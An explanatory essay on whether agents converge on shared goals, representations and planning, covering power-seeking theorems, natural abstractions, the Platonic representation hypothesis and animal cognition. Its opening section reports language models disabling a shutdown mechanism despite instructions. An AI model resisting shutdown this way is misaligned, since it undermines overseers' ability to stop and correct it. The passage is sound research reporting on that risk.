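Some subgoals help with many different final goals. A delivery robot, for example, will usually do better if its battery is charged and nobody switches it off, whatever it has to deliver. Writers who expect advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility often conclude that such systems will try to gain resources and resist shutdown.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a robot at a junction can enter a cupboard that locks behind it, or go to a lobby and from there into one of three rooms:

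```
junction ──► cupboard
    │
    └──────► lobby ──► office
               ├─────► kitchen
               └─────► workshop
```

The robot stays for ever in the cupboard or in whichever room it chooses, and aims to maximise its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the cupboard and the three rooms. The cupboard has the highest reward in only six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to go to the lobby. Any four different rewards give the same count.

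The general theorem compares two actions. If the long-run outcomes available after the first include a copy of all those available after the second, then for any reward function, at least half of the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make the first action at least as good. Being switched off, like entering the cupboard, leaves only one possible future, so for most rearrangements the best policy avoids it.

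The result depends on how much the agent discounts delayed rewards and on what it is rewarded for. Suppose the lobby itself has no reward, the other rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the robot multiplies rewards by γ for each step of delay. The lobby is then the better choice with probability 0.75γ, which is about 0.68 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.375 when γ is 0.5. The asymmetry can also disappear if rewards depend on everything the robot does instead of where it ends up, because it can press as many sequences of buttons in the cupboard as in the kitchen.

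More importantly, the theorem is about how many reward functions favour an option, while developers choose one particular function. If they reward the robot for entering the cupboard, the best policy enters the cupboard, no matter how many other reward functions would favour the lobby. Trained policies also usually aren't optimal. A robot that earned its rewards in the kitchen may have learned only the habit of going there. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner himself argued that training reinforces whatever computations led to reward, which need not produce an agent that aims at reward.

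Later work tried to close this gap. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that the counting argument also applies to agents that aren't optimal, provided that changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes, as with general-purpose search. Most settings then lead towards the larger set of outcomes, but training might not produce a typical setting. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proved in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) that, under simplifying assumptions, a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their proof still assumes that the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards.

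Some direct evidence comes from language models. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when explicitly told not to interfere with it, and in one setting this happened in up to 97% of runs. The rate varied greatly with the wording and placement of the instructions.

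The argument about convergent subgoals predicts this behaviour, since a model can't finish its tasks after a shutdown. But a model could also act this way because training had rewarded it for removing obstacles, without working out what the shutdown would prevent. A better test would compare shutdowns that interrupt the task with shutdowns that come after it. A model that protects its ability to finish should resist only the first kind, while one with a general habit of removing obstacles might resist both.

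## Do different learners form the same representation of the world?

A capable agent may have to carry certain information about its surroundings, but two agents in the same world could organise that information into quite different concepts. If agents tend to form the same concepts, what we find inside one should help us understand others.

### Summaries that matter at a distance

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. You need little more than its temperature and pressure to predict how hard it will push on a piston or how much it will warm a cold room. The position and speed of each molecule also have effects, but collisions scramble these so quickly that nobody across the room could use them.

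John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this example. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides it into three claims. The first is that many different agents that develop under selection in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, or high-level summaries. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions people already use. The third is that they consist mostly of information that is still relevant far from where it originated.

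His "telephone theorem" supports the last claim. It assumes a world in which things directly affect only their neighbours, so influence has to cross a series of boundaries to reach anything distant. Only information that crosses these boundaries almost perfectly survives over long distances. Suppose people in a line whisper a yes-or-no message to each other, and each gets it wrong one time in ten. The tenth person to receive it has the original message with probability 0.55, and for the thirtieth the probability is barely above 0.5. In an insulated container of gas, by contrast, collisions conserve the total energy exactly, so the temperature survives while the molecular details are lost.

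The theorem describes only the world, and Wentworth says in the interview that his mathematics does not yet cover which agents would converge on the same representation. He also points out that agents could behave optimally without converging, because an agent could encrypt everything it observes, work on the encrypted version and decrypt the result. He expects convergence to come from selection for solutions that still work when the data or the agent's own parameters change slightly.

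His evidence includes how small children learn words. There are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple" that no child could find the right one by elimination, yet one or two examples are often enough. Children must therefore already have a short list of likely concepts. This is good evidence that people share concepts with each other, but people also have similar brains, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of minds.

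### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between them with a latent, a variable that neither observes directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

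- Mediation: once you know the latent, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of a gas. You can measure it accurately in either portion, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one portion gives you almost no further information about those in the other.

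If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent on their own, and Bob's latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's too.

An example with rain gauges shows why redundancy matters. Suppose two villages always have the same weather, rainy and dry days are equally common, and each village has one gauge that is right 90% of the time. Alice's model of the readings uses the weather as its latent. Bob's model uses the first village's reading as its latent, and predicts that the second village's reading will match it with probability 0.82. The two models make identical predictions about the readings, but Bob's latent gives the wrong weather one time in ten.

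If each village now has 25 gauges with independent errors, the majority in either village is wrong less than once in a million days, so each village's readings practically determine the weather. Any latent variable that fully explains why the villages agree must then determine the weather too, no matter how strangely Bob thinks about rain.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Alice can be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her latent, because Bob is always free to use either one as his. Both results tolerate small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and both batches nearly always have the same majority side. Knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that is.

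The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, since Bob's may contain much that Alice's doesn't. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. But a natural latent may not exist, as in the example of the villages with one gauge each. The theorem also assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observables.

The paper suggests but does not prove that many minds would come to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observables, so it should suit a system with limited memory. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from any one of the observables alone, so it should be useful to a system that has to cope with missing inputs.

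### Agents with the same tasks

Nayebi proves a convergence result based on performance, as a corollary of his theorem on memory. Two agents' memories will be the same apart from their labels under these conditions:

- Both agents face the same distribution of histories and the same distribution of bets.
- The average regret of both approaches zero.
- Neither memory makes superfluous distinctions, so it treats two histories alike whenever they call for the same clear bets.
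- Whenever two histories don't call for the same clear bets, the evaluation includes bets on which they clearly call for opposite answers.

Suppose two robots bet on whether the lift has power and whether a waxed floor will make them slip. They need to distinguish four situations. One robot might number the situations from 1 to 4 while the other uses a pair of switches, but a table with four rows would translate between the two encodings. A third robot that also remembers the day of the week can bet just as well with 28 memory states. We can work out the first robot's memory from the third's, but we can't work out the third's from the first's, because the first doesn't record the day.

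The result therefore depends heavily on the condition that a memory contains no superfluous distinctions, since low regret ensures only that it contains the necessary ones. Large trained networks are unlikely to meet this condition strictly, because ordinary training doesn't remove all the information a task doesn't require.

When two agents face different tasks, the corollary doesn't apply, and their representations may have nothing in common. Suppose one robot bets only on the lift and another only on the floor. Each needs just two memory states, and if the lift's power is independent of the wax, neither robot's memory carries any information about the other's. If both sometimes bet on the lift, both must at least keep track of its power. Agents can also learn different representations of the same environment. The taxi networks trained on random walks learned a much better map of Manhattan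 than those trained on shortest routes.

Even where the corollary applies, two robots' representations can differ by any relabelling. The robots therefore don't have to store similar situations in similar ways, although most measurements of networks compare this.

### Measuring similarity

We can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the networks may have different sizes and arrange the same information differently. Researchers instead give both networks the same items and compare how the items relate to each other within each network. Suppose one network receives photographs, another receives captions, and each stores an item as a single number:

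| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Bus | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Text network | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

A common measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, we list its k nearest neighbours in each network, and then average the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists of item i's k nearest neighbours in networks A and B, and n is the number of items. With k = 1, the two networks give the same neighbour for all three vehicles but for none of the animals, so the overlap is 0.5. The cat's nearest neighbour is the dog in one network and the horse in the other. With k = 2, every item's neighbours are the other two members of its category, so the overlap is 1. Random neighbours would give an average overlap of 0.2 with k = 1 and 0.4 with k =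 2. The networks form the same categories but arrange the animals differently, and the overlap shows this difference only with k = 1.

Other measures also use the distances between items. One of them, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the full table of similarities between items. If the text network stored the vehicles at 100, 101 and 103, every item would keep the same nearest neighbours, but the text network's CKA with the picture network would change.

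### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are two kinds of shadow cast by the same reality.

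Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on many tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones. They then gave vision models pictures from Wikipedia and language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. However, this overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

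They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised learner that judges which observations occur close together. The similarity it assigns to observations a and b is

log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

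If two things each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4, plus the constant. If pictures and words both recorded every event in full, these probabilities and similarities would be the same for both.

Real pictures and captions lose information. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey a belief in the freedom of speech. More detailed captions raised the overlap in their experiments, which fits the idea that lost information limits it. The proof also doesn't cover systems built for one narrow purpose, which may do better with shortcuts.

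### Tests of the evidence

Some of the similarity found between networks comes from the way it is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that even two unrelated networks get a positive score on centered kernel alignment (CKA), and that this score grows as their activations have more dimensions relative to the number of test items. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers. Deeper networks look more similar because they have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs.

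Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions and repeating the measurement many times. They set a threshold c that 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. A real score s then becomes (s − c) ÷ (1 − c), or zero if s is below c. For example, with a threshold of 0.3, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.29. The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on distances or overall geometry. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence of a wider trend.

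Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers all the items at once and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In the example above, the two networks' trees share three of their five links. Across real vision and language models, more capable models tended to share more links, even after the correction for chance. This trend weakened as the researchers required the lengths of the shared links to match more closely.

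In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links that the real models shared. The tree therefore mostly repeats the neighbour test with k = 1. They also show that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a trend present at a fixed layer. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared models at fixed layers, CKA still rose with model size after correction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

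The number of items matters even more. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with far more items among which to find neighbours:

| Items available | Overlap with k = 10 | Overlap with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

With only 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions, a vision model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. As the collection grew, the overlap held steady between two networks that both process pictures, or both process text. Between pictures and text, it was stable only when k, the number of neighbours compared, grew to stay at 1% of the items. Better language models had also tended to match vision models more closely, but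 this trend levelled off among recent models.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the fixed k, which covers shorter distances in a larger collection. This doesn't restore the original claim, because identical representations would agree at every distance. The networks seem to share broad categories but not the finer structure within them.

Agreement between networks also doesn't show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to some foxes, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "dog or fox". Two networks with this state would match perfectly in either case. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the representations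 are converging to. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the shared categories could reflect human interests as much as the structure of the world.

### Networks and brains

Brains offer a more independent comparison because they develop differently from artificial networks. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to be better at predicting the recorded responses of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a broader prediction from the Platonic hypothesis, which is that larger and more competent networks should resemble brains more if brains share the representation that networks are approaching.

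Comparisons between networks and brains have the same measurement problems. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that a flexible fit between a network and neurons can make them seem more alike than they are, and that changing the measure can change which network looks most like the brain.

The best-known dispute concerns grid cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a triangular grid across the floor. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to track its position from its speed and changes of direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns without being programmed to. This suggested that evolution and training had produced the same solution.

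Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Nearly all succeeded, but only about a tenth developed grid-like patterns. Whether the patterns appeared depended on details such as how the researchers represented position in the networks' target output. Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory already predicted which of these details would produce grids.

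Both sides can be right about the mechanism, but the experiments show that the task alone doesn't determine how a network represents position. A network that tracks its position must contain information about it, but can store that information in many ways. The resemblance to grid cells is evidence of convergence only if the extra conditions also hold in the brain for independent reasons, and researchers did not choose them because they produce grids.

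### Which kinds of convergence have support

The theory best supports the claim that different learners converge in what information they represent. Agents that do well at the same tasks must all make the distinctions those tasks require, and agents that make the same predictions can translate between their natural latents where these exist. Neither result requires the agents to organise the information in the same way.

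Experiments find some similarity in how different learners arrange their representations. The representations of networks trained separately on pictures and text match well above chance on broad categories, but there is little evidence that they match in fine detail, and the evidence on overall geometry is disputed. Claims that networks and brains share a particular code, such as a grid code, depend on assumptions beyond the task.

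Nearly all of this evidence concerns how networks represent pictures, words or positions, not how they predict the effects of actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models of action as largely unexplored. Two networks could therefore sort the same scenes into the same categories and still predict different effects from the same action.

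## Do animals, people and machines share these properties?

We can ask whether animals, people and machines represent their world, plan and communicate, even though they arose by very different routes. Researchers can change what a neural network represents and see what happens, but they can seldom do this with an animal. Most of the evidence about animals therefore comes from behaviour, and its strength depends on how well each experiment rules out simpler explanations.

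### Learning a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that rewards gradually connect what a rat senses at a junction in a maze with the turn it makes there. Supporters of this view often compared the process to a telephone switchboard, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. Edward Tolman argued instead that rats learn the layout of the maze, and called this knowledge a cognitive map.

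*Tell me why* describes Edward Tolman's best-known test, run with Charles Honzik on three groups of hungry rats. One group found food at the end of a maze from the first day and steadily got faster. Another never found food and improved little. The third first found food on the eleventh day. It soon caught up with the first group and overtook it, so these rats had been learning the maze before they found any food there.

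Perhaps leaving the maze was a small reward that taught the rats to head for the exit. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) describe an experiment in which some rats explored until they reached the empty goal. Others explored for the same length of time before the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The second group later learned the route to food more slowly than the first, but faster than rats that hadn't explored, so the reward of leaving explains only part of the benefit of exploring.

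Such "latent learning" doesn't require planning. Menezes and colleagues simulated agents that used a successor representation, which stores predictions of where the agent's habits will take it. After 50 trials without rewards, these agents learned faster than new ones once rewards began, even though they never worked through possible routes before moving. As in the rats, exploration helped most when it ended at the future goal.

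Finding a shortcut would be better evidence of a map. In 1946, Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and opened 18 new ones. They excluded the six shortest new paths from the results. Of 53 rats, 19 (36%) chose the path that led towards the food, compared with about 8% expected by chance.

Later experiments have mostly failed to repeat Tolman's result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 studies and found that animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, the animals preferred paths next to the one they had learned. A lamp behind the food could have guided the rats in the original maze, but animals in later experiments rarely headed for the lamp either. No other flaw fully explains the difference. The original result is weak evidence for mental maps.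 The failures are also weak evidence against them, because rats that have walked only one route know little about the space around it, much like the taxi network trained only on shortest routes.

### Brain activity ahead of the rat

Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look back and forth between the paths. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, they do this more when a choice is hard or the rewards have changed, and no longer do it once a simple rule works.

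Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats, a brain region with "place cells" that fire when an animal is at a particular location. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* explains that while a rat stood still and looked around at the junction where a mistake had the worst consequences, place cells for locations along the alternative routes tended to fire in sequence. *The hippocampus and exploration* adds that this firing was coordinated across many cells, so it was unlikely to be random noise.

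The hippocampal sequences might still reflect memory, or have no effect on the rat's choice. *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration* reports that they can also represent places behind the rat. In one study, the activity tended to represent places ahead of rats as they left a reward and places behind them as they approached one.

In 2023, Chongxi Lai and colleagues connected rats' hippocampal activity to a virtual world. The rats learned to move themselves or an object to a goal by producing the activity that represents distant places. This shows that rats can activate such representations to reach a goal, but not that they use them to compare routes. A stronger test would be to alter a sequence of this activity at a junction and see whether the rat turns the other way, as researchers did with the Sokoban network's plans.

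### Storing food for tomorrow

Jays hide food and retrieve it later. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues had eight California scrub-jays spend alternate mornings in two compartments, one that always contained breakfast and one that had no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds couldn't hide it. One evening they unexpectedly received whole food items and could use both compartments. *Time in mind* reports that they hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other.

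Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021) discuss two simpler explanations in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*. Jays might remember where they hid the food they retrieve, and learn to repeat what worked. Raby's design excludes this because the birds had only one chance to hide food. Alternatively, jays may tend to store each food where they have found less of it, which would spread their supplies and limit losses to thieves. This tendency would produce the same result without the jays thinking about the next day.

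To separate the second explanation from planning, Amodio and colleagues rotated three compartments every three days and alternated two foods every two days. For example:

| Compartment | Food on its three days | Next food in the sequence | Spreading predicts storing | Planning predicts storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Peanut, macadamia, peanut | Macadamia | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| B | Macadamia, peanut, macadamia | Peanut | Peanuts | Macadamias |
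| C | Peanut, macadamia, peanut | Macadamia | Macadamias | Peanuts |

Nine Eurasian jays did neither, and their behaviour best fitted an even spread across the compartments. A second experiment with eight of these birds, which alternated food with no food, had the same result. However, this version requires a bird to combine two cycles, which is harder than learning that one room never has breakfast, so it doesn't refute planning in the original experiment. But *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the original result did not replicate in Canada jays, so the case for planning still depends heavily on the eight birds in the original experiment.

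### Choosing tools in advance

New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools in the wild. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) gave crows a stick that they could use to pull a stone from a tube. Dropping the stone on a platform released meat. Another tube contained a second stick, which was useless for this task.

In earlier experiments, crows could see every part of these multi-step problems, so they might have learned each step separately or kept doing whatever seemed to bring the food closer. Gruber and colleagues therefore hid the stages from each other and added a useless tool. Of 11 crows that began with this problem, four soon reached 16 correct trials out of 20, with at most five errors. In a harder experiment, the crow sometimes had to ignore both hidden tools and take a stone straight to the meat. Four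 of eight crows passed, taking 25 to 69 trials.

A crow could also carry its tool from one apparatus to the next and decide on the spot. In 2018, the researchers counted this as an error, but one crow still got all 20 trials right and another got 16. Rewards during the test may have taught the slower birds which choice worked, so the birds that were right from the start provide better evidence. When the crows had to remember which apparatus worked, rather than which tool, all three crows tested passed one version of the task within 20 trials, but none passed the other version that quickly.

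*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) tested whether crows choose a tool for a particular later task or just take the one that past rewards have made most attractive. A crow saw a baited apparatus for a minute. Five minutes later, in another compartment, it chose among a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a small piece of apple. After another ten minutes, it could return to the apparatus.

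While the crows were learning this sequence, the stick was the only useful tool. In the test they needed the stone or the hook in alternate trials, so the stick, which had been rewarded most, was always wrong. A crow choosing at random would be correct in two of its ten trials on average. The four crows were correct in 9, 7, 7 and 3.

The crows had already learned which tool worked with each apparatus, so a crow might have picked the stone just because it remembered the platform, without expecting to use the stone later. Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that plans should then take the apple. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because eight of the nine crows share names with crows in the earlier study and appear to be the same birds.

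### Detours by jumping spiders

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. David Hill had suggested that jumping spiders make detours by heading for objects that bring them closer to their prey. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) tested this in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, using 12 arrangements of bent rods. In each arrangement, only one of two routes led to a dead spider.

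The *Portia* could see the prey from a starting platform, but not after climbing down. Some routes began by leading away from the prey, and some required walking past the start of the wrong route. The researchers sealed the prey to remove its smell, cleaned the apparatus after each test and used each *Portia* only once. More *Portia* chose the correct route than the wrong one, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of arrangements. Hill's rule can't explain why they chose routes that began by leading away from the prey.

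*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment in which researchers removed the prey once the spider had left its viewpoint. Even so, 251 spiders chose the correct route and 15 the wrong one. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (Cross and Jackson, 2019), the spiders always had a detour available and sometimes also had a direct path across the water. With the direct path, 49 of 60 spiders headed straight for the prey. Without it, 38 of 60 took the detour. When the spiders saw pieces of leaf instead of prey, none of 49 took it, so they weren't just following any path they saw.

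These spiders had no training on the task and only one trial, so they can't have learned the solution from rewards. But they may not need much of a model. A spider could trace the route backwards from the prey with its eyes, then remember only where to start. That would still be planning, because the spider would work out where a route leads before taking it. The scene would provide most of the information, though, as in Brooks's idea of using the world as its own model.

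### Four kinds of signalling

Many bacteria release a small molecule and switch on certain genes once enough of it has built up. This is called quorum sensing. For example, *Aliivibrio fischeri* glows inside a squid's light organ, where the cells are crowded, but hardly at all in open water. If N is the number of cells in a given volume, p is the rate at which each releases the molecule and d is the rate at which the molecule disappears, its concentration settles at

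c = pN ÷ d

A bacterium that responds to the concentration of a molecule that cells release can't distinguish many neighbours in moving water from a few in a confined space. Rosemary Redfield therefore suggested in 2002 that cells may use the molecule to detect whether other substances they release would drift away. If that alone explains why they release it, the molecule is not a signal to other cells. In 2007, Stephen Diggle and colleagues showed that this kind of response, called quorum sensing, can bring shared benefits in one species, and that mutants that don't respond can exploit those benefits. This supports a social function in that species. Under both explanations, the cells respond to a concentration without planning.

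A honeybee that has found food dances in the dark hive to tell other bees where the food is. If the bee waggles 40° to the right of vertical, the food is 40° to the right of the sun's direction. A longer waggle means a greater distance, at roughly a second per kilometre. The dance has displaced reference, meaning that it refers to something absent.

Adrian Wenner argued that recruited bees find food by smell. In 2005, Joe Riley and colleagues tested this by tracking recruits with radar, including some they had released up to 250 metres from the hive. These displaced bees flew as though they had started from the hive, so they ended up in the wrong place, as we would expect if they were following the dance's directions. The dance's code is compositional and works for new combinations of direction and distance, but bees can't use it to discuss anything else. A dancer also doesn't need to predict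 what its audience will do.

Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of these calls when no predator was there. The monkeys ran into trees after leopard calls, looked up after eagle calls and looked down after snake calls. Since the monkeys had no predator to see, the calls must carry information about the kind of danger and not only express fear. The experiment doesn't show whether a leopard call means "leopard" or "climb a tree".

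An animal's alarm call doesn't show that the caller plans to inform anyone. Cheney and Seyfarth found that macaque mothers did not call more when their offspring hadn't seen a danger. Chimpanzees may differ, since Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that the chimpanzees they studied called more about a model snake when others nearby seemed unaware of it.

Nicaraguan Sign Language shows how grammar can develop. Deaf children in Nicaragua had little contact with each other until a special school opened in Managua in 1977. They brought gestures they had used at home and created a shared system, which later groups of children learned and changed.

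In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek asked Nicaraguan signers from three successive groups to describe events such as a character rolling down a hill. The first group often expressed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. Later groups more often made one sign for rolling and then another for going down, and they could recombine these signs with others. They can't have copied this from hearing Nicaraguans, whose gestures combined rolling and descent even more consistently than the first group's signs. New learners added structure that nobody designed, as in the experiments on passing on invented languages.

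### Where the properties come apart

| Agent | Represents its world? | Plans? | Communicates? | What comes apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature only | No | No | Control without a rich model |
| Quorum-sensing bacteria | A chemical concentration | No evidence | Probably | Signalling without planning |
| Dancing honeybees | Location of food | Not needed for the dance | Yes | Displaced reference without planning |
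| Vervets giving alarm calls | Kinds of predator | Not needed for the calls | Yes | Specific signals without a plan to inform |
| Rats in mazes | Yes | Suggestive evidence | Not tested here | Learning a layout before using it |
| Jays storing food | Past food locations | Disputed | Not tested here | Provision for the future, perhaps without foresight |
| Crows with tools | Hidden tools and tasks | Good evidence in a few birds | Not tested here | Planning without language |
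| *Portia* on detours | Route to prey | Good evidence over short routes | Not needed | Planning with a very small brain |
| People | Yes | Yes | Yes, with grammar | All three occur together |
| Othello network | Yes | Not shown | No | Prediction without action |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | No | Planning without communication |
| Networks in referential games | Some task-relevant features | Not shown | Yes | Signalling without human concepts |
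| Language models | Partly | Limited internal evidence | Yes | Fluent language with uncertain planning |

The Othello network predicts but doesn't act, because it learned to continue records of random games and its predictions didn't affect which moves came next. The table shows only what the evidence supports for particular tasks, so honeybees, for instance, may plan in other situations.

### Colonies and firms

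In *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, Hallgren (2026) points out that researchers in different fields disagree about whether simple systems are agents. A slime mould, a single cell without a nervous system, can find the shortest path through a maze by spreading along every route and withdrawing from the worse ones. A control theorist may call this minimal agency based on feedback, while a cognitive scientist may deny that it is agency at all. Hallgren treats agency as a way of modelling a system and judges the model by how well it predicts. By the broader definition used here, the slime mould is an agent because its responses steer it to food, but there is no sign that it plans.

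A bacterial population that becomes resistant to an antibiotic is a weaker candidate. Hallgren notes that its behaviour can resemble military tactics, with some cells protecting others. But evolutionary biologists can explain much of this behaviour by differences in survival and reproduction, without assuming that the population observes the drug and chooses a response.

A honeybee swarm looking for a home is a better candidate. Scouts inspect possible sites and dance for the good ones, and the swarm moves after enough scouts gather at one site. In 2012, Thomas Seeley and colleagues found that scouts for one site also use a "stop signal" that makes scouts for rival sites dance less. The Sokoban network's competing paths suppress each other in a similar way. The swarm represents each option by the number of scouts that support it, and no single bee has to compare all the sites. The swarm compares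 sites before it moves, but it does this by visiting them instead of predicting what it would find there. The dances pass information within the swarm, so they don't show that it communicates with other swarms.

A colony can also have properties that its members lack. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt found that adding a third, inferior nest changed which of two nests individual ants preferred, but didn't affect the choices of whole colonies.

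Firms pass all three tests more easily. They keep accounts and forecasts, compare budgets before spending money, and send messages to customers and rivals. Much of this depends on their members' abilities, but a firm's decisions aren't always those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if demand will rise and a permit will arrive:

| Director | Will demand rise? | Will the permit arrive? | Build? |
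|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the directors accepts each reason for building, but a majority also votes not to build. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group needs procedures that keep its judgements consistent. For example, it could vote only on the two reasons and act on the results. The firm would then build, although most directors think it shouldn't.

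A written business plan is good evidence of planning only if changing it would change what the firm does. The same is true of a model's written reasoning and what the model does.

### How many times did planning arise?

If unrelated agents developed the same property under similar conditions, it is more likely to reflect something general about agents. Related agents may have inherited it. For example, *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators* (Cross and Jackson, 2016) found that all 15 species of jumping spider tested chose the correct detour more often than the wrong one. The ability is widespread among these spiders, but they may have inherited it from a common ancestor, so we can't count it as 15 separate origins.

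*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* proposes that pausing to consider options emerged in early mammals. If so, rats and people inherited this ability from a common ancestor. Boeckle and colleagues argue that planning for tool use evolved separately in crows and people, whose last common ancestor lived over 300 million years ago. That is plausible, but both lineages inherited a hippocampus and many other parts of the brain from that ancestor.

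Spiders and humans may share some of the abilities needed for planning. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* argues that these animals got both abilities from their last common ancestor. Working memory lets an animal keep a goal or a planned action in mind after it loses sight of its prey. Planning could therefore have arisen separately in spiders and mammals from an ability that both inherited.

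Shared ancestry can also explain similar signals. In 2019, Franziska Wegdell and colleagues flew a drone over green monkeys in Senegal. The monkeys responded with calls very similar to the eagle alarms of East African vervets, even though the two lineages separated about 3.5 million years ago. The children who developed Nicaraguan Sign Language had human brains, so their new language isn't an independent origin of the capacity for language.

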